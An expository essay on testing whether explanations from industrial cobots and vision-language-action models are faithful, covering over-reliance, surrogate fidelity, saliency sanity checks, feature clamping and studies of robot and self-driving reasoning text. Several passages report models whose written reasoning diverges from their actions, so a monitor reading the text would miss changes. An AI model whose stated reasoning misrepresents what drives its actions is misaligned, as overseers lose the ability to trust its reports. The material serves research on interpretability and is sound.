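Critics worry that a fluent explanation makes a wrong answer harder to reject. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a paper about AI assistants, cites earlier findings that written explanations supporting an AI's prediction cause over-reliance, because people tend to believe plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about robots that use language models, but it is a position paper without an experiment.

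Even a true explanation can lead people to trust a robot too much. Wang and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who received explanations trusted an unreliable system more. The explanations worked rather like excuses. At the conveyor, "I missed that part because of the dust" could be true and still persuade a worker that the robot is otherwise reliable, when it also misjudges parts on blue trays.

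More transparency does not necessarily prevent over-reliance. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) tested a family healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. Participants were more likely to trust the robot, and they most often explained the discrepancy by assuming that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. This tendency appeared at both low and high levels of transparency. A factory worker who clearly remembers loading a part might similarly trust a screen that displays "No part loaded" over their own memory.

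Explanations that reveal uncertainty have worked better. In *Engaging with AI*, written explanations improved calibration only slightly, and not significantly, while confidence levels helped people rely on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Wang and colleagues' confidence figures also improved decisions about a faulty robot. Both results suggest that people can use a warning if it separates more reliable cases from less reliable ones.

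A confidence figure is useful to the extent that it is lower when the robot is more likely to be wrong. In the example of the 200 parts, the robot is right 65% of the time overall. If it displayed "65% confident" for every part, the figure would be correct on average but would not help anyone decide which parts to check. To be useful, it would have to show about 90% for ordinary parts and 40% for unusual ones. A neural network that has never seen a blue tray may report high confidence in a wrong verdict, encouraging the worker to accept it.

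An explanation could help in such cases by naming a condition the robot cannot check. The message "No loading signal. This sensor cannot distinguish an empty belt from a dirty lens" gives the worker a reason to look at the belt, and the robot does not have to estimate a probability. But an engineer would have to know about the limitation and write it into the message, and none of the experiments here tested such a message with a physical cobot.

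*Adjust for Trust* suggests showing people supporting explanations only when their trust is low, on the hypothesis that this will reduce under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance. But low trust may be justified. If a worker has correctly begun to doubt the robot's verdicts on blue trays, a persuasive explanation could undo what the worker has learned. The system would also need to account for how reliable the robot is in the current case.

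The objection and the reply can both be true because they concern different kinds of explanation. An argument for the robot's answer can make people more likely to accept it whether it is right or wrong, while an accurate warning can make them less likely to accept a wrong answer. Most of the evidence for both effects comes from AI assistants and simulations, so it does not establish how large either would be for people working beside a real cobot.

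Measuring these effects on a production line would take planning, because a good inspection robot makes few mistakes. If it misjudges one part in 100, a trial would need about 5,000 parts to produce 50 wrong verdicts. Engineers could instead mix in parts whose condition they already know, including unusual ones that the robot tends to misjudge, and inspect parts again later to keep defective ones from leaving the factory. Workers would need to be free to accept or check each verdict. The factory could then show them a verdict alone, with a supporting reason, or with a warning about uncertainty, and compare how often they accept right and wrong verdicts in each case.

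## How can one test whether an explanation reflects the robot's decision process?

Workers who correctly predict what a robot will do may still be wrong about why it does it. An explanation can fit everything a robot has done but cite a factor the robot ignores, if that factor has always occurred together with the real cause. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that neither users' perceptions nor performance measures can establish whether an explanation is faithful to the robot's decision process. Tests of faithfulness therefore have to involve the robot's policy.

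### A rule that fits 1,000 cycles

Suppose a neural network now decides when the conveyor robot inspects. It receives two inputs, the feed signal and the camera image. In 1,000 logged cycles, the feed signal and the presence of a part always coincided: 700 times the signal was on and a part was there, and 300 times the signal was off and the belt was empty. The robot inspected in the 700 cycles and waited in the 300. (The numbers are invented.)

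Suppose explanation software extracts the rule "I inspect when the feed is on", which fits every logged cycle. The rule "I inspect when I see a part" fits them all too, because the feed was on whenever the robot saw a part, and off otherwise. Logging more cycles won't distinguish the two rules as long as these conditions keep coinciding.

An engineer therefore runs 50 more cycles with a part present and the signal switched off. The feed rule predicts no inspections, but the robot inspects all 50 parts. The camera is its only other input, so the robot was relying on the camera.

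The robot might still inspect when either the signal is on or a part is visible. To find out, the engineer also needs cycles with the signal on and no part. All these cycles should be scattered at random among normal ones, because if they all ran in the evening, the evening light could explain the difference.

A single inspection with the signal off is enough to refute the feed rule. The other 49 cycles help to estimate how consistently the robot inspects when the signal is off. Even if it inspects in all 50, its true rate of waiting in such cycles could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

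### Scoring a surrogate model

The feed rule is a surrogate model, and researchers usually score surrogates by their fidelity. *ReShap* (2026), a method for explaining game-playing policies, uses the common definition, the share of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σₛ 1{surrogate(s) = policy(s)}

The expression after the sum is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. The feed rule scores 100% on the original log. With the 50 extra cycles included, it still scores 1,000/1,050, or 95.2%, even though it scores zero on those 50 cycles alone. Fidelity therefore depends heavily on the choice of test states.

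Separate error rates are more informative than overall fidelity. The false-positive rate is the share of the robot's waits in which the rule predicts an inspection, here 0 of 300. The false-negative rate is the share of its inspections that the rule fails to predict, here 50 of 750, or 6.7%. Reporting these rates separately matters most for rare actions. If a cobot stops for a person in 10 of 1,000 cycles, the rule "I never stop" has a fidelity of 99% but a false-negative rate of 100%.

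For actions such as joint speeds, which rarely match exactly, *ORCAID* (2026) measures the average squared difference between the surrogate's output and the policy's. It also runs the surrogate on the task and compares its rewards with the policy's, as Terra and colleagues did with their extracted rules.

Fidelity can also drop sharply when conditions change. *xSRL* (2024) scored several parts of its explanations separately, and for one simulated agent the score for actions fell to 42.8% when an attacker disturbed the agent. A factory that measures fidelity only during normal operation won't know whether the explanations remain faithful during a fault.

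A stronger standard is exact equivalence, where the surrogate gives the same output as the policy for every possible input. The feed rule would not meet this standard. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method that compiles a tree ensemble, a model that combines many decision trees, into a single tree with identical outputs. But even checking whether a tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. The method also doesn't cover the neural networks that process a robot's camera images.

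A surrogate with high fidelity may also miss what makes a policy good. In the regression tasks of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely tracked a network's outputs but predicted the real data less well than the network did. Similarly, a surrogate could reproduce nearly all of a cobot's movements but lack the small corrections that keep the cobot from dropping parts.

### Forcing the named cause

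The feed signal is easy to change because it is a separate input. But many explanations of learned policies are about something inside the network, such as a decision to close the gripper, and testing them requires changing the network's internal values.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, did this with vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot motions. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal values as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They named a feature after a fact, such as "gripper closing next", if the fact was true nearly every time the feature was active. They counted the name as valid only if the fact was also true at least 90% of the time the feature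 was active in episodes they had not used to choose the name.

So far, a feature's name has the same weakness as the feed rule, because it shows only that two things occur together. The researchers therefore clamped individual features, fixing them at a high value while a simulated robot worked. With a policy called OpenVLA, this had the expected effect for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping random features barely changed it.

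With another policy, π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Clamping a feature named for movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when the researchers clamped random features. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions and argue that the name still identifies the quantity the policy acts through. But an engineer who strengthened that feature to correct the robot would make things worse, and could not have predicted this from the record of past behaviour.

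Clamping also forces a feature to a value that may be unusual in normal work. It can show that the feature can influence the policy's actions, but not that the feature caused a particular failure.

A language model then writes a short note about each failure from the record of named features. Ahmed and colleagues found that 85% to 89% of the language model's answers about OpenVLA's grasps, holds, placements and motions matched that record. Yet the notes gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases. On a physical arm that placed a pot and its lid on a stove, they did so in three of the eight cases the researchers could score. A mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well as the language model in simulation. The record lacked the concepts needed to distinguish one type of failure from another.

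Clamping internal features also doesn't show when the robot needs each input. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that finding this out requires changing the actual inputs and following the effects through later states and actions. For example, briefly hiding the edge of a part may shift the gripper by only a millimetre, but the part may slip out five seconds later. A test that compares only the next action would record almost no effect.

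### Hiding what the explanation marks as important

When an explanation marks parts of an input as important, researchers can test it by removing those parts and measuring the robot's performance. In the usual procedure, described in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they also remove the same amount of unmarked input. If the marked parts matter, removing them should make the robot perform much worse, while removing the unmarked input should make little difference.

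Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, developed this idea for π0.5 in simulation. Their software blurs random sets of image regions 100 times, measures how much the robot's action changes each time, and averages the result for each region. They then calculate what share of the most important regions lies on things irrelevant to the task, such as a wall, a reflection or a stray object.

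Across 41 tasks, π0.5 succeeded less often when it relied more on such irrelevant regions (r = −0.77). This was the strongest correlation among five cut-offs for "most important", and the tasks included unfamiliar ones on which the robot would probably have done worse anyway. Still, a factory could use a measure like this before installation to detect that an inspection robot has learned to watch the trays. The measure may also help identify which camera the problem comes from. When the robot closed a jar, 2% to 15% of the most important regions in its wrist camera's image were irrelevant, compared with 24% to 56% in the front camera's image.

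To check the maps, the researchers altered only irrelevant regions in 1,000 episodes and compared how much the map changed with how much the action changed. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.78, depending on the kind of alteration. Maps of the network's attention weights, a quicker and popular alternative, had correlations between 0.49 and 0.64.

The comparison somewhat favours their method, which already builds its maps from changes in the action. For a similar reason, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) used an insertion test instead of a deletion test. The insertion test starts with a completely obscured image, uncovers the most important regions first and measures how quickly the agent's confidence returns.

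Deletion and insertion can also give opposite verdicts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that established measures can rank the same two explanations in reverse order. Two of these measures are easy to apply to the conveyor. Let s be the probability that the robot inspects:

sufficiency = s(everything) − s(only the named input)

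comprehensiveness = s(everything) − s(everything except the named input)

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a different network uses the feed signal, the part's outline and the part's shadow, and the outline and the shadow carry the same information (again with invented numbers):

| Inputs the network receives | Probability of inspecting |
|---|---|
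| Outline, shadow and signal | 0.9 |
| Outline only | 0.7 |
| Signal only | 0.5 |
| Shadow and signal (outline removed) | 0.9 |
| Outline and shadow (signal removed) | 0.7 |

For the explanation "because of the outline", sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. For "because of the signal", sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The outline explanation scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, and the signal explanation scores better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

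Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" leaves some choices open, and that testers should justify those choices by the purpose of the explanation. Their example is the notice a bank sends after refusing credit, but the advice also applies well to robots. Someone deciding whether it is safe to reach into a robot's work cell needs to know what would be enough on its own to make the arm move, which is closer to sufficiency. A maintenance engineer deciding what to fix needs to know what would change the behaviour if it were different, which is closer to comprehensiveness.

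### Scrambling the network

A saliency map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests for image classifiers on this idea. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

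The Gradients and GradCAM methods passed both tests. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the whole network was random. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines in an image without using the network. They look convincing because people expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

For some other methods, the bird was still visible in the map after the scrambling, but a numerical comparison that distinguished positive from negative values showed almost no agreement with the original. An engineer judging such maps by eye would miss the change.

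The test can reject a method, but passing it proves little, because a map that changes along with the weights may still mark the wrong region. The result also depends on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with specially designed tasks, and Guided BackProp passed.

Researchers soon applied weight scrambling to game-playing agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a comparison of five methods that cover or alter parts of the image. The researchers who made the comparison recommended first working out which kind of alteration suits the task. Ahmed and colleagues have since used a similar control on robot policies. Their naming procedure found no nameable features in an untrained copy of OpenVLA, so the names reflect something the policy learned. A factory could ask the supplier of any explanation tool for the same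 comparison, since it requires only a second, untrained network and some recorded images.

### Changing the scene instead of the pixels

Covering part of an image with a grey square creates a picture that the robot would never see in practice, so its reaction may reveal little about how it would respond to a real change. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) therefore changed the situation rather than the image, using versions of two Atari video games in which they could move any object.

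In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. According to a well-known account, trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and the saliency maps did highlight the area around the tunnel. If the account were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. It grew fainter when the bricks moved one way and stronger when they moved the other, so the map depended on the tunnel's position.

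In the maze game Amidar, the maps marked the on-screen score. The researchers froze the score, made it count down or changed it at random. Each change affected how many points the agent went on to earn, but the maps stayed much the same, so the agent's behaviour could change a great deal without the explanation showing it.

Atrey and colleagues also found 46 claims in earlier research that used saliency maps to interpret agents' behaviour. Only three were supported by additional or more direct experimental evidence. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but are not enough on their own to explain it. They recommend stating each hypothesis in a form that an experiment could refute. Such a hypothesis would say that an object is salient, that the agent has therefore learned to recognise it, and that this leads the agent to behave in a certain way.

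For the conveyor, the hypothesis might be that the tray is salient because the network has learned to recognise blue, and that this makes the arm wait. Swapping in a grey tray of the same shape tests this directly, provided nothing else changes. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it also alters something it should have left alone, for example if the person changing the tray leaves a hand in the picture. Similarly, stopping the belt to test the feed signal would switch the signal off but also hold the part still in front of the camera, so the engineer should override the value sent to the network and let the belt run.

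### Asking a reader to predict new cases

A faithful explanation should help people predict what the policy will do next. Wachowiak and colleagues describe Doshi-Velez and Kim's distinction between forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output in a new situation, and counterfactual simulation, in which they say what would have to change to produce a different output.

How much the test can show depends on which new situations it uses. Readers of the feed rule would predict all 1,000 ordinary cycles correctly and all 50 altered ones incorrectly. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found a similar dependence with language models. People and other language models predicted a model's answers to altered questions, both with and without its explanation. The explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points when a weaker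 model made the predictions and by about 15 when a stronger one did, but the gain varied considerably with how the researchers altered the questions.

Better predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Hong and Roth began from evidence that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, yet readers still benefited from them. A reader may pick up a useful pattern or already know enough about the subject to guess well. Testing the same readers without the explanation controls for what they already know, but it can't show whether the policy uses the pattern they learned.

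Some studies also ask people to predict what the explanation would output instead of what the policy would do. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), participants looked at situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and inferred which action the tree would choose. This measures whether people can read the tree. To test whether they understood the original policy, the study would have needed to ask them to predict that policy's action, particularly where the tree disagrees with it.

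### Planting a fault

An engineer can test an explanation by creating a fault on purpose, because the true cause is then known in advance. Hayes and Shah did this with their inspection robot, and the HEXAR tests scored explanations in the same way. This is the most direct test for someone who wants to use explanations to find faults, and it works for any explanation, whether a template, a tree or a language model produced it.

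Testers can also plant a fault in a learned network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Because the researchers knew which object determined the answer, they could check whether the maps marked it. An inspection team could train a spare network on images in which every rejected part lies on a blue tray, then swap trays to confirm that the network relies on tray color. The team could then check whether the explanation software mentions the tray.

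As with HEXAR, the result covers only faults that somebody thought of. A fair test would keep the faults secret from the software's designers and include harmless distractions, such as a camera warning that had no effect on the robot. It should also include runs without a fault, since software that always reports a sensor fault will be correct in every run where the sensor is faulty.

### Should a factory explain a black box at all?

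These tests would be unnecessary if people could read the policy directly. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build interpretable models and that explaining opaque ones is likely to perpetuate bad practices. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

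*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), a later paper that disagrees with Rudin, summarizes her main argument. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model completely would be the same as that model, and nobody would need the original, so any explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. She also objects that a saliency map shows only which parts of an image a network uses. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites her warning that these methods can be "misleading and often wrong" alongside many later negative results.

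The argument is hard to answer when an explanation covers a whole policy. The exact trees for tree ensembles strengthen it, because a factory with a readable tree that behaves identically to the ensemble might as well run the tree. The argument is weaker against an explanation of one decision. "I waited because the loading signal was off" leaves out nearly everything about the policy, but it can still be true of the robot's decision at 14:32, and an engineer can test it by restoring the recorded state and switching the signal on.

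The task may also have no readable policy. For many materials, nobody can write a short list of rules that finds scratches in a photograph as well as a trained network does. Rudin's supporters can fairly answer that developers often don't try to build a readable version, so a factory should ask for evidence that one performed worse.

The two sides are easier to reconcile for a cobot than for a credit score because a cobot's software has separate parts. Decisions about when to move, stop or wait rarely need a neural network, and a readable behaviour tree can make them. Wachowiak and colleagues make a similar point about planning software, where an explanation can use the same symbols as the planner and faithfulness is seldom the main difficulty. The image-processing network still needs explaining after the fact, and explanations of it should count as hypotheses until someone has tested them.

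### Which tests can run in a work cell?

The safest tests use recordings on a computer that isn't connected to the arm. An engineer can calculate fidelity and both error rates, scramble a copy of the network, and blur regions of stored images. Speed hardly matters in these tests. Zhang and colleagues report that their method takes about 5.2 seconds to explain each decision, while the policy takes 0.08 seconds to make one. Explaining every decision in a ten-second movement would therefore take about 11 minutes, which is far too slow for an operator but acceptable for an engineer reviewing the recordings the next morning.

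Swapping trays, overriding the feed signal and planting a harmless sensor fault all require the real cell, because recordings can't show how the robot would have responded. Each of these tests may make the arm move when the people nearby expect it to stay still. In the feed-signal test, anyone who believed the rule would have thought it safe to reach in while the signal was off, but the arm would have moved 50 times. The engineer should run these tests at reduced speed, with nobody within reach and the safety scanner, guard switches and emergency stop working normally. Scrap parts are better than customers' parts, and every altered cycle needs a label in the log so that nobody mistakes it for production data.

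Tests that clamp features inside the network belong in simulation because clamping can drive an arm steadily in one direction. Ahmed and colleagues have so far done this only with simulated robots. Tests that introduce faults in the safety sensors also belong in simulation, as does any test of whether the robot stops because it has detected a person. An engineer can repeat this last test in the real cell with a dummy, but only after the simulated robot has passed.

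A simulator may lack something the policy depends on, such as a reflection from the factory's skylight or the exact blue of a supplier's trays. Even if an explanation passes a test in simulation, the engineer should still run a harmless version of the test on the real robot, and repeat it after each retraining because the new network may rely on different cues.

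## Can the reasoning text of a vision-language-action robot be taken as its explanation?

Saliency maps and extracted rules come from software added to a finished policy. Some newer robots run on neural networks that generate reasoning text before each movement. A worker can read this text without added software, but whether it explains the movement depends on how the network uses it.

### From camera image to movement

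Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, describe how one vision-language-action model, DeepThinkVLA, gets from a camera image and an instruction to a motion:

1. An image encoder converts the camera image into tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process.
2. The language model receives these tokens together with the instruction.
3. It writes a short passage that names the objects in the scene and states the next motion.
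4. Using the image, the instruction and the passage, it outputs ten small actions at once. Each action consists of seven numbers, which set how the gripper moves, turns, and opens or closes.
5. The robot carries out the ten actions, takes a new image and starts again.

The passage in step 3 is called an embodied chain of thought. Many vision-language-action models skip this step and go straight from image and instruction to motion.

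Suppose the conveyor robot runs on a model of this type and writes, "The part has a scratch on its left edge. Place it in the reject tray." The network writes this text before the arm moves, so it isn't post-hoc in origin. But a worker who finds a good part in the reject tray will read the logged text as the reason for the rejection. The text therefore needs to meet the same standard as any other explanation.

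Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write the process as a product of two probabilities:

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

Here o is what the robot observes, z is the text and a is the motion. The first factor is the probability of writing this text given the observation, and the second is the probability of making this motion given both. Because the second factor is conditioned on o as well as z, the network can compute the motion directly from the image without using the text.

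The text can therefore fail as an explanation in two ways. First, it can misdescribe the scene, for example by calling a reflection a scratch. If the arm rejects the part because of the supposed scratch, the text still gives the robot's actual reason, and an engineer can use it to find the fault. Second, the motion may not depend on the text. If the text correctly reports a scratch but the arm would have rejected the part anyway because the tray is blue, the text describes the scene accurately without explaining the action.

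### Changing the words and watching the arm

Trinh and colleagues tested whether DeepThinkVLA's motion depends on its reasoning text by editing the text before the network computed the motion. They replaced each object name with another, so that "turn the knob on the stove" might become "turn the knob on the cream cheese". The robot was a simulated arm doing ten household tasks on a tabletop, with 600 attempts per condition.

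| Instruction | Reasoning text | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Taken from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The reasoning text influences the robot's motion but does not fully control it. With the image and instruction unchanged, wrong names in the text lowered success by 20.8 percentage points. When the instruction was wrong, correct text raised success by 47.8 points, with improvement on all ten tasks. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance. They had also predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but the gap was 38 points.

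The motions depended mainly on the object names in the text. Trinh and colleagues had earlier corrupted the text in seven ways, including reordered sentences, reversed direction words and random words, and swapping the object names did the most damage. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that the motions were insensitive to the order of the steps, spatial terms and whether the words made sense together. A worker could therefore learn from such text which object the arm was going for, but should be much more careful about relying on it for a sequence or a location.

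The drop in performance also depended on the task. In an earlier run, swapping names lowered performance by 19.3 points on these ten tasks, which share a single scene, so only language determines what the robot should do. The drop was 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other groups of tasks, where the scene or the fixed form of the task largely determines the correct action.

Karnik and colleagues reached a more negative result with the same model. They used a harder version of the benchmark, with changed lighting, textures and surrounding objects, and ran the same 100 attempts with different texts. The robot succeeded in 86% of attempts with its own text, 87% with wrong object names, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences was statistically significant.

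The choice of tasks probably explains much of the conflict. Karnik and colleagues' benchmark covers all four groups of tasks. Trinh and colleagues found a loss of three to six points in three of those groups, which would be easy to miss in 100 attempts. The two teams also edited the text differently.

Altering the text changed the gripper command in 19% to 27% of cases, depending on the edit, but the changes did not follow the meaning of the words. Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's own text with what the gripper did next. About 81% of the passages stated an intention to grasp or release something. The fingers then moved more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction in 9.0% of these cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the remaining 76.1%.

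Some of the missing movements may have come later, since ten small actions can end before the gripper reaches the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain by delay. When the text described an upcoming release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

In the same study, improving the accuracy of the text did not make the robot more successful. Karnik and colleagues trained a second network to detect when a passage was heading for a mistake and steer its wording. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by another AI model, but the robot's success rate over 1,509 attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%. A factory that measured only the accuracy of the text could therefore mistake this change for an improvement in the robot's performance.

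Results for one model may not hold for another. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another model, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning text and the instruction named different tasks. The robot completed the task named in the text in 94.2% of trials and never completed the instructed one. For that robot, the text would be a good guide to what the arm was trying to do, even when it contradicted the operator's instruction.

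### Choosing a motion that fits the plan

Software can reject a robot's motions when they don't follow its reasoning text. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this while the robot works. The robot's model writes a plan that includes the next step, such as picking up the soup, and then proposes up to ten sequences of motions for that step. A simulator runs each sequence to its end. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then judges from the plan, the starting image and the predicted final image whether the motions would achieve the step. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

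In one set of tests on familiar simulated tasks, the robot's plans were always correct, and most failures came from its motions. The check raised success to between 94% and 97%. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, the robot succeeded in 45% of attempts, over 17 percentage points more than with the next-best method. The check can't help if none of the ten proposed motions fits the plan, and the vision-language model is sometimes wrong about fine contact between the gripper and the object.

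Wu and colleagues call a mismatch between the plan and the physical outcome a lack of faithfulness. This meaning is narrower than one that includes what produced the action. In their system, the plan affects which motion the robot carries out, because the check selects for motions that match the plan. But a motion that puts a part in the reject tray would pass the check whether the network had planned the rejection because of a scratch or because of a blue tray. The check would make "Place it in the reject tray" a reliable record of what the robot did, but the worker still would not know why the robot rejected the part.

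The experiments were all in simulation, where the software could test each motion on an exact copy of the scene. A factory would need a digital twin (a simulated copy of its own cell) or a learned model that predicts what the camera will see. Either could wrongly predict how a part slips.

### How researchers score the text of self-driving cars

Much of the other evidence comes from driving, where the motion is a planned path for the next few seconds. The numerical results don't transfer to a cobot, but the scoring methods do, and they have the same weaknesses there.

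Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, a workshop paper, examined 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from NVIDIA. They ran it three times on each of 100 recorded clips. Their headline result, a reasoning fidelity of 42.5%, is the average of two scores for the 282 outputs with labelled obstacles nearby. The first compares the things named in the text with those in the scene:

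entity fidelity = |named and present| / |named or relevant|

If the text mentions only the car ahead, but the scene also contains a pedestrian on the pavement and a car in the next lane, the score is 33%, because the text mentions one of the three things the measure counts as relevant. The score would be the same even if the car ahead was the only reason for braking. The measure counts pedestrians up to 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to the side, so a short and accurate reason can score badly. The average score was 35.3%.

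The other score, action fidelity, is 1 if the planned path matches the stated action and 0 if it doesn't. For example, a path matches "stop" only if its final speed is below half a metre per second. Action fidelity averaged 49.6%.

Mayumu and colleagues also report a mean consistency of 48.3% between the stated action and the path, regardless of whether the text described the scene correctly. They give no separate formula for this figure, and it is hard to reconcile with the 78 mismatches they count. The breakdown by stated action is more useful. Text about keeping to the lane always matched the path, but when the text announced a stop, the car's path continued in 37.9% of cases. A similar error in a cobot cell would be serious because someone who reads "stopping" may reach into the cell.

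The researchers then blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of each image. In 14.3% of 265 outputs, the path changed while the text stayed the same, so anyone monitoring the text would have missed the change. Both changed in 83.4% of outputs, which the researchers count as faithful. That label is generous because, in 88 of the 100 clips, the model wrote different texts for the same scene when only the random seed changed. Some of the changes in the text may therefore have had nothing to do with the altered images.

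Foutter and colleagues distinguish useful reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. The text in their model has three parts: a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "yield". They check five links:

- whether the description fits the camera image
- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the decision follows from the justification
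- whether the path carries out the decision
- whether the path also fits the justification

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made these judgements, which matched those of the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link.

The researchers trained a smaller model to imitate Gemini's judgements and used its verdicts as a reward while training the driving model. After this training, 61.4% of the outputs were consistent on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, compared with 57.5% after training that rewarded agreement with an expert's reasoning and 43.4% after training for accurate paths alone. The reported gains of 4% and 18% are these differences in percentage points. The average path error was about 4% larger than with training for accuracy alone.

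Gemini's judgements shaped the reward and also decided the final score, so part of the gain may come from text tailored to those judgements. The researchers also tested unusual hazards, such as a fallen cyclist edited into the image. They report that their model's text and path both responded correctly 1.6 times as often as a leading model's, but the percentages (7.6% and 4.6%) correspond to about five scenes and three, so the result is less conclusive than the ratio suggests.

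### Why agreement can't establish the cause

All of these scores compare the text with the scene or the motion. Foutter and colleagues prove that, with a perfect judge, a model that derives its actions from its text would pass all their checks. They also point out that passing doesn't prove a model works this way, because it can write perfectly consistent text and compute the motion separately, both from the image.

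In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a driving model, ORION, that seems to do this. In simulated traffic, ORION's text agreed with its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took text that had accompanied braking and inserted it when the road was empty. This shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, as one would expect if the car followed its text.

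Shuffling the words had practically the same effect (81.4%). Replacing the whole text with the word "depicts", repeated, shortened the path even more often (90.4%) and by nearly twice the distance. The text therefore influenced the car through something other than its meaning.

Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, showed the opposite pattern. Its text often disagreed with its actions, partly because the model kept writing that the car should brake after it had slowed to a crawl. Yet inserted text changed the car's driving in the way its meaning would suggest. Inserting text about a stopped vehicle when the road was empty reduced the distance the car travelled in 5.9 seconds by 20.1 metres. With "road is clear, accelerate" inserted, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped without this text. The same text had no effect when a stopped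 car blocked the lane.

The simulator probably exaggerated these effects, because its images looked unlike the real roads on which NVIDIA had trained the model. But Karnik and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they steered Alpamayo 1.5 towards more accurate text, collisions in 300 difficult simulated clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

Anyone who chose between these two models by how well text and action agree would pick ORION, even though its text is the worse explanation. The text in Alpamayo 1.5 affects its driving, so an error in the text can also cause a driving error.

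An engineer could run the same comparison on the conveyor robot's stored images, with the arm disconnected. Suppose the network rejected 100 parts and described each one as scratched (the numbers are invented). The engineer changes "scratched" to "undamaged" and "reject tray" to "good tray", and the planned motion now ends at the good tray in 80 cases. The engineer then repeats the test with shuffled words. If these redirect only five parts, the meaning of the text matters, but if they redirect 78, it probably doesn't. The engineer should also feed the network's own unchanged text back in, as Nguyen and colleagues did, to check that inserting text has no effect of its own.

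### Reading the network as well as its text

Researchers have also begun to look inside these networks for the reasons behind a robot's actions, which would help with the many models that write no text. The internal values are hard to read directly because, as Ahmed and colleagues explain, a network represents far more quantities than a layer has numbers. Each number therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as the gripper's next action, is spread over several numbers. To name and clamp features, they used sparse autoencoders, which are designed to undo this mixing.

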